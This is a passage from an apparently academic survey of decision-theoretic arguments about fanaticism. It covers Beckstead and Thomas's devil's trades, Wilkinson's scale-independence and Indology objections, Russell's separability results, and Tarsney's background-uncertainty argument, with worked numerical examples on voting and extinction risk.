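Every trade looks excellent, but someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are three possible responses:

- Recklessness, which is Beckstead and Thomas's name for fanaticism, accepts the whole series, however small the final probability.
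- Timidity refuses a trade somewhere. However strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff for which no increase, however large, makes up for a slight drop.
- Non-transitive preference accepts each trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

The only three responses are to accept timidity, accept recklessness or deny that "better than" is transitive. If timidity is false, a large enough payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A series of tickets, each better than the one before but slightly less likely to pay out, can then lead from certainty to any probability above zero in a finite number of steps. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so recklessness is true.

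Agents who hold the views described so far would stop trading with the devil at very different points. An agent that multiplies in full and values every year equally makes all the trades, since each one multiplies its expected years by 9.99. An agent with the bounded function given earlier, applied to years instead of lives, makes six. It then has a 99.4% chance of a million years, which have a utility of 999.001. The next trade would multiply its probability by 0.999, and no number of years has a utility above 1,000, so nothing the devil could offer would be worth the extra risk. An agent that uses tail discounting with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and otherwise values every year equally, makes 9,205 trades, which together exchange a guaranteed year for about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a longer life.

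Beckstead and Thomas show that refusing the devil at some point commits an agent to odder refusals. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A new design would save 10,000 people in 99% of the winning cases and 999 in the other 1%. The next would save 100,000 and 998 in those cases, and so on. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. An agent timid enough to prefer the original raffle must object to at least one of the changes. The agent with the bounded function objects to the seventh, which gives a 9.9% chance of saving ten billion people instead of one billion, and a 0.1% chance of saving 993 people instead of 994.

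Tail discounting gives stranger results near its threshold. If one option has a probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives, and another has a probability just above it of creating one life, tail discounting ranks the first no higher than the second, even if the two probabilities differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

Infinite payoffs create a different problem for reckless agents. They would give up any finite life for a tiny chance of a long enough one. Living for ever would be better still, so they would also give up any finite life for the same chance of that. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is very confident that nobody can produce infinite value. If it were reckless, it would probably spend nearly everything it had on looking for a way to produce it, instead of building a utopia, and would continue until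 it was completely certain of failure.

Someone who finds timidity more convincing than recklessness may still have to be reckless if she isn't sure. Suppose she has some confidence in each of several theories of value, and both the theories and her own preferences rank options by expected utility. Suppose she also prefers one option to another whenever it is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. By Harsanyi's theorem, her utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those has no upper limit, neither does the sum, however little confidence she has in that theory. She can avoid this by following only the theory she finds most credible, but then she no longer treats uncertainty about value like other uncertainty.

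### Wilkinson's dilemma

Wilkinson (2020) grants in *In defence of fanaticism* that refusing one of the devil's trades might seem less odd than accepting fanaticism. His next argument uses a principle he calls Scale Independence. It means that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it should remain so after we multiply every value in both by the same positive number.

If fanaticism is false, there is some probability, say one in a trillion, and some good, say saving 100 people for certain, such that no prize at those odds is better than that good. An agent that accepts this may still give up saving one person for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a big enough prize. If so, its preferences depend on scale, because it would refuse to give up saving 100 people for the same chance of a prize 100 times as big.

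With the bounded function, an agent's choices depend on scale even at ordinary odds. The agent prefers an even chance of saving ten people to saving four for certain (4.95 units against 3.98), but it prefers saving 4,000 people for certain to an even chance of saving 10,000 (800 units against 454.5).

The other possibility is that the agent wouldn't give up even the smallest certain good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize. We can divide the probabilities between 1 and one in a trillion into steps as small as we like. If a big enough prize could always make up for going down one step, the steps together would lead back to fanaticism. So at some step, no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial good at the higher one. A tiny difference in probability then matters more than the difference between an almost worthless good and the largest prize anyone can describe.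 Wilkinson adds that people can't measure their own degrees of belief precisely enough to know which side of such a step they are on.

People who limit utility can reject Scale Independence. Wilkinson defends the principle by assuming that the value of an outcome is the total value of the lives in it, and that this total has no natural unit, so only ratios between differences in value could matter to a choice. Someone whose main aim is for the world to reach a certain level of value will think that absolute amounts matter too. People who use a threshold can keep the principle, but they have to accept the jump.

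### Small changes to a middling probability

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices are rarely between a tiny chance of success and no chance. For example, a voter's candidate already has a fair chance of winning, and one more vote raises it slightly. People who dislike fanaticism will presumably object to sacrificing a lot for such a slight increase as well. But an agent that always refuses such sacrifices ends up with preferences that form a cycle.

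Suppose an agent would always rather save one more person for certain than avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing any number of people. A ball will be drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbered balls, and at first 1,000 people will be saved whichever ball is drawn. The agent can then make 1,000 changes. Each change adds one to the number of people saved for every ball, but subtracts 1,000 from the number for one ball, a different one each time. The agent sees each change as an improvement. But after all 1,000 changes, the number for each ball has gone up by 1,000 and down by 1,000, so the final arrangement is the same as the first.

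The general result requires only that any outcome can be improved, that the agent prefers a better sure outcome to a worse one, and that its preferences never form a circle. Such an agent can't always prefer a substantial sure gain to a tiny change in probability, although it may sometimes have no preference between the two. The result applies to the usual forms of bounded utility and tail discounting, which don't allow such circles, so neither view fully satisfies critics of fanaticism.

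An independent reason for breaking the chain at one point instead of another would settle the dispute over chains. For example, the seventh refusal would be sensible if someone could explain why a million happy years are nearly as good as any life could be. At present, people mostly choose limits and thresholds because these stop the chain. Fanatics need a reason to distrust the common reaction to the last ticket. Wilkinson cites research in which jurors convicted just as readily when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. This shows that people handle small probabilities badly, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to keep the certain year of life when they understand the odds.

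### Egypt and the Indus Valley

If the value of the world is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, then whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. This is the Egyptology objection, a standard argument against averaging views. Wilkinson extends it to everyone who rejects fanaticism.

It applies most obviously to bounded utility, as the earlier case about humanity's past showed. Beckstead and Thomas have a version that applies to every timid theory. Suppose an agent with the bounded function can take either an even bet on creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives or a one-in-a-million long shot at creating a billion. The even bet is worth about 500 units and the long shot about 0.001. But suppose also that a distant galaxy, which the agent can't affect, will contain a billion happy people in exactly the cases where the even bet would succeed.

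| Happy lives | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.000001 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the distant galaxy, whatever the agent does | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Added by the even bet | 10⁸⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| Added by the long shot | 0 | 1 billion | 0 |

With the galaxy included, the even bet has an expected utility of 500 and the long shot 500.0005. The agent therefore takes the long shot, although the even bet is 500,000 times as likely to succeed and would create vastly more lives if it did.

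Beckstead and Thomas think it obvious that lives in a distant galaxy shouldn't affect which option is better. The principle behind this is separability: if one option is better than another, it is still better when the same distant lives are added to both. Together with the idea that a much greater chance of many more lives is better, separability implies fanaticism.

Tail discounting does better when the agent knows what happened in the past. A known past adds the same value to every outcome, so it doesn't change how the options rank. But Wilkinson uses stochastic dominance to show that uncertainty about the past can reverse the ranking. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Almost no decision theorist denies that the dominating option is better. If the agent is uncertain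 enough about the value of past lives, a risky option can dominate a safe one that the agent would prefer if it knew that value. The section on background uncertainty below gives an example.

This leads to what Wilkinson calls the Indology objection. Suppose the agent is instead uncertain about how good life was in the Indus Valley Civilisation, which archaeologists know less about than they do about Egypt. The agent must now choose the risky option. If it spent years finding out exactly how good life was there, it would no longer consider the risky option better, whatever it discovered. The agent knows this in advance, yet it can't act on that knowledge without doing the research.

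Tarsney describes a case in which it seems sensible to consider distant lives that our choice doesn't affect. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spaceships that would let a few people start again elsewhere. Design 1 works only if one theory of physics is true, and Design 2 works only if an equally likely rival theory is true. The theory on which Design 1 works also implies that the universe contains millions of other civilisations, while the rival theory implies that humans are probably alone. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer Design 2, because there will then very probably be a flourishing civilisation somewhere, whichever theory is true.

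### The same troubles for fanatics

Russell (2021) argues in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that fanatics can't rely on separability either. Suppose all that matters is the number of happy lives. Lottery W is a St Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes. Lotteries X and Y depend on the same tosses and one toss of a bonus coin.

| Lives created if the first heads is on toss 1, 2, 3, … | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
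|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 4, 8, … |
| X | 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 7, 15, … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |
| Two copies of W | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |

X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of creating three, a 1/8 chance of creating seven, and so on. W has the same probabilities but creates one more life in each case, so it stochastically dominates both. By separability, W on Earth and another copy of W in a distant galaxy should then be better than X on Earth and Y in that galaxy. But the last two rows of the table are identical, so neither combination is better.

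If stochastic dominance holds and only numbers of lives matter, separability is therefore false, and distant lives sometimes affect which option is better. Fanatics can adopt a version of separability that covers only options with finitely many possible outcomes. That version still leads to fanaticism, but Russell asks what could justify it without also justifying the general principle. Opponents of fanaticism can keep the general principle by giving each galaxy its own limited utility and adding the results. They must then accept that no improvement in one galaxy can outweigh a large enough loss in another.

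The Indology objection also applies to fanatics. It relies on a principle of reflection: if one option wouldn't be better than another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, it isn't better now. Fanatics violate this principle. Fanaticism implies that for any prize there is another so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, then a third so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble with these prizes and probabilities is better than every prize it could yield. Russell and Yoaav Isaacs call such a gamble improper. The St Petersburg game is the best-known example, but this construction doesn't assume expected utility theory.

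The earlier case of two St Petersburg tickets shows how this violates reflection. The ticket with slightly better prizes is better before either game is played, but once its prize is known, the fanatic will prefer the other ticket, whatever that prize is. Wilkinson finds that people who reject fanaticism also violate reflection.

Russell supports reflection with an argument about the value of information, adapted from joint work with Isaacs. A person who can take an option or leave it could instead commit to taking it only if, given some further fact, it turns out to be at least as good as leaving it. This commitment uses more information, so it should be at least as good as leaving the option, but it can be worse if reflection fails.

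Fanatics can still accept Savage's sure-thing principle, which uses similar reasoning but only for a finite number of possible answers. Russell proves that this principle implies fanaticism, about gains or about losses, if known distant facts never affect a choice. The proof also assumes stochastic dominance, a way to offset changes in one place with changes in another, and a modest ability to compare gambles.

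One of Russell's examples, extended to losses, shows why it is hard to stop tiny probabilities from driving decisions. Suppose the utility of n units of value is −2⁻ⁿ, so that 0 units have a utility of −1 and 1 unit has a utility of −1/2. Ten more units of value in ancient Egypt would divide every utility by 1,024, and no choice would change. Utility never rises above zero, so a tiny chance of a huge gain carries little weight. But each unit lost makes utility twice as negative. Losing 10 units has a utility of −1,024, while a one-in-a-million risk of losing 30 has an expected utility of about −1,075. The agent would therefore accept a certain loss of 10 units to avoid that risk.

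The general versions of separability and reflection count against fanaticism, while the versions restricted to finite cases support it. A reason for accepting either principle would settle the question if it clearly applied only to finite cases or clearly extended beyond them. If it applied only to finite cases, fanatics could use the restricted principles without contradiction. Otherwise, they would have to give up the reasoning that makes the distant-galaxy and Indology arguments attractive. Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the consistent views.

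### Background uncertainty

An agent that cares about all lives equally is uncertain about much that its choice can't change, such as how many animals have ever lived and whether their lives were good. Tarsney argues that this background uncertainty often makes stochastic dominance favour the option with the higher expected value. Even an agent that doesn't generally maximise expected value may then have to choose that option.

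Suppose one option saves one person for certain, and another saves 100 people with probability p and otherwise nobody. On their own, neither option dominates the other, because the sure thing has a better chance of saving at least one person and the gamble has a better chance of saving at least 100. Suppose there is also a background value, measured in lives, that doesn't depend on the choice. Its most likely value is zero, and every other value is 1% less likely than the value one life closer to zero.

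Consider the chance that the total, counting both the background and the people saved, reaches some level. The sure thing reaches it when the background is no more than 1 unit short. If the gamble fails, it reaches the level only when the background alone does. If it succeeds, it reaches the level when the background is no more than 100 units short. The gamble therefore has at least as good a chance of reaching the level if

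p × P(background is 1 to 100 units short) ≥ P(background is exactly 1 unit short).

This condition is hardest to meet at low levels, where each further unit down is less likely. There, the probability that the background is 1 to 100 units short is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ = 63.4

times the probability that it is exactly 1 unit short. The gamble dominates if p is above 1/63.4, or about 1.58%. A 2% chance of saving 100 people is then better than saving one for certain for any agent that respects stochastic dominance, even if its utility has a low limit.

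A larger prize adds more terms to the sum, but the total never goes above 100. If p is below 1%, the gamble therefore can't dominate, however many people it might save. Widening the background uncertainty lowers this minimum:

| Fall in probability per unit of background | Minimum p for a prize of 100 | Minimum p for a prize of 1,000 | Minimum p however large the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.58% | 1.00% | 1% |
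| 0.1% | 1.05% | 0.158% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1.005% | 0.105% | 0.01% |
| Expected value alone | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |

As the background gets wider, the minimum probability for each prize approaches what expected value requires. But for any given background, some probabilities are so small that no prize is large enough. Tarsney proves general versions of both results. In his main examples, the smallest probability that can matter is roughly the sure gain divided by the spread of the background.

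The same numbers illustrate the Indology objection. An agent that uses tail discounting with a 3% threshold prefers saving one person to a 2% chance of saving 100 if it knows the background value, whatever that value is. If the agent is uncertain about that value in the way described and respects stochastic dominance, it must prefer the gamble.

The shape of the uncertainty matters as well as its width. With a bell curve, the gamble would never dominate, because far enough below the middle, each further unit down is much less likely than the one before. Wilkinson reports an answer from Tarsney's earlier work, which is that a reasonable agent isn't sure which distribution is right, and if it gives even a little credence to heavier-tailed distributions, the average of all of them has heavy tails too.

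### From voting to extinction

Tarsney estimates that past human and animal lives alone make the background uncertain by at least the equivalent of billions of human lives, assuming that value adds up across lives and that everyone's life counts equally. An agent choosing between saving one person and a long shot then has to follow expected value even at probabilities well below one in a million. This range plausibly includes deciding whether to vote in a national election, where a vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of changing the result.

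Reducing the risk of human extinction is a harder case. Saving a life through the best public health charities costs about $3,500. On a cautious estimate, the same money could lower the risk of extinction by about 1.4 in 10¹³, and on a more hopeful one by about 3.5 in 10¹⁰. Tarsney divides these figures by 100, because survival may not lead to an enormously valuable future. The results, 1.4 in 10¹⁵ and 3.5 in 10¹², fall on either side of his estimate of the smallest probability that can matter. He thinks a careful analysis would probably favour reducing the risk, since even a 1% chance that the hopeful figure is right would be enough.

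He doesn't extend this to every remote danger. Anyone might unknowingly be the first carrier of a disease that could wipe out humanity. An agent that multiplied this tiny probability by the full stakes might have to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work. Stochastic dominance probably doesn't require this, because the precautions are very burdensome and reduce the risk by very little.

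Tarsney's position, Constrained Permissivism, lies between fanaticism and its opposite. He considers it irrational to be a fanatic without exception, because such agents can foresee that they will exchange the better St Petersburg ticket described earlier for a worse one. He also considers it irrational to refuse every small change in probability, because doing so leads to the circle in the urn case. On his view, an agent may limit its utility or have no preference between some safe options and some long shots. It may even maximise expected value in any finite set of gambles, but it mustn't plan to exchange every possible prize of a St Petersburg game for a new ticket.

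This position raises difficulties for both fanatics and their critics. Fanatics can reply that some bad exchanges are unavoidable in infinite cases and don't show that anyone is irrational. Tarsney admits that he would consider this reply if he found the case for fanaticism convincing. Critics of fanaticism have to accept that a person may rationally give up a guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of something better. People who think that a rational agent can compare any two options will reject the gaps in preference. Russell makes a related complaint about an earlier theory by Tarsney, in which stochastic dominance was the only requirement. He calls its rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because it doesn't rank refusing a fanatical gamble above accepting it.

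The argument from background uncertainty also fails for anyone who, like Barrett, judges options by the difference they make, because such a person ignores the background and sometimes violates stochastic dominance. Tarsney replies that we should care about how well things turn out, not how much of it was our own doing. Wilkinson also accepts stochastic dominance, but finds it absurd that uncertainty about the ancient world should decide between a safe option and a risky one, and prefers to accept fanaticism.

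Better estimates of the spread and tails of the background could settle which long shots stochastic dominance favours, at least for people who add up value impartially. But it takes a philosophical argument to settle whether they should choose by the total value of the world or only by their own effect on it. If only their own effect matters, the background is irrelevant to the calculation.
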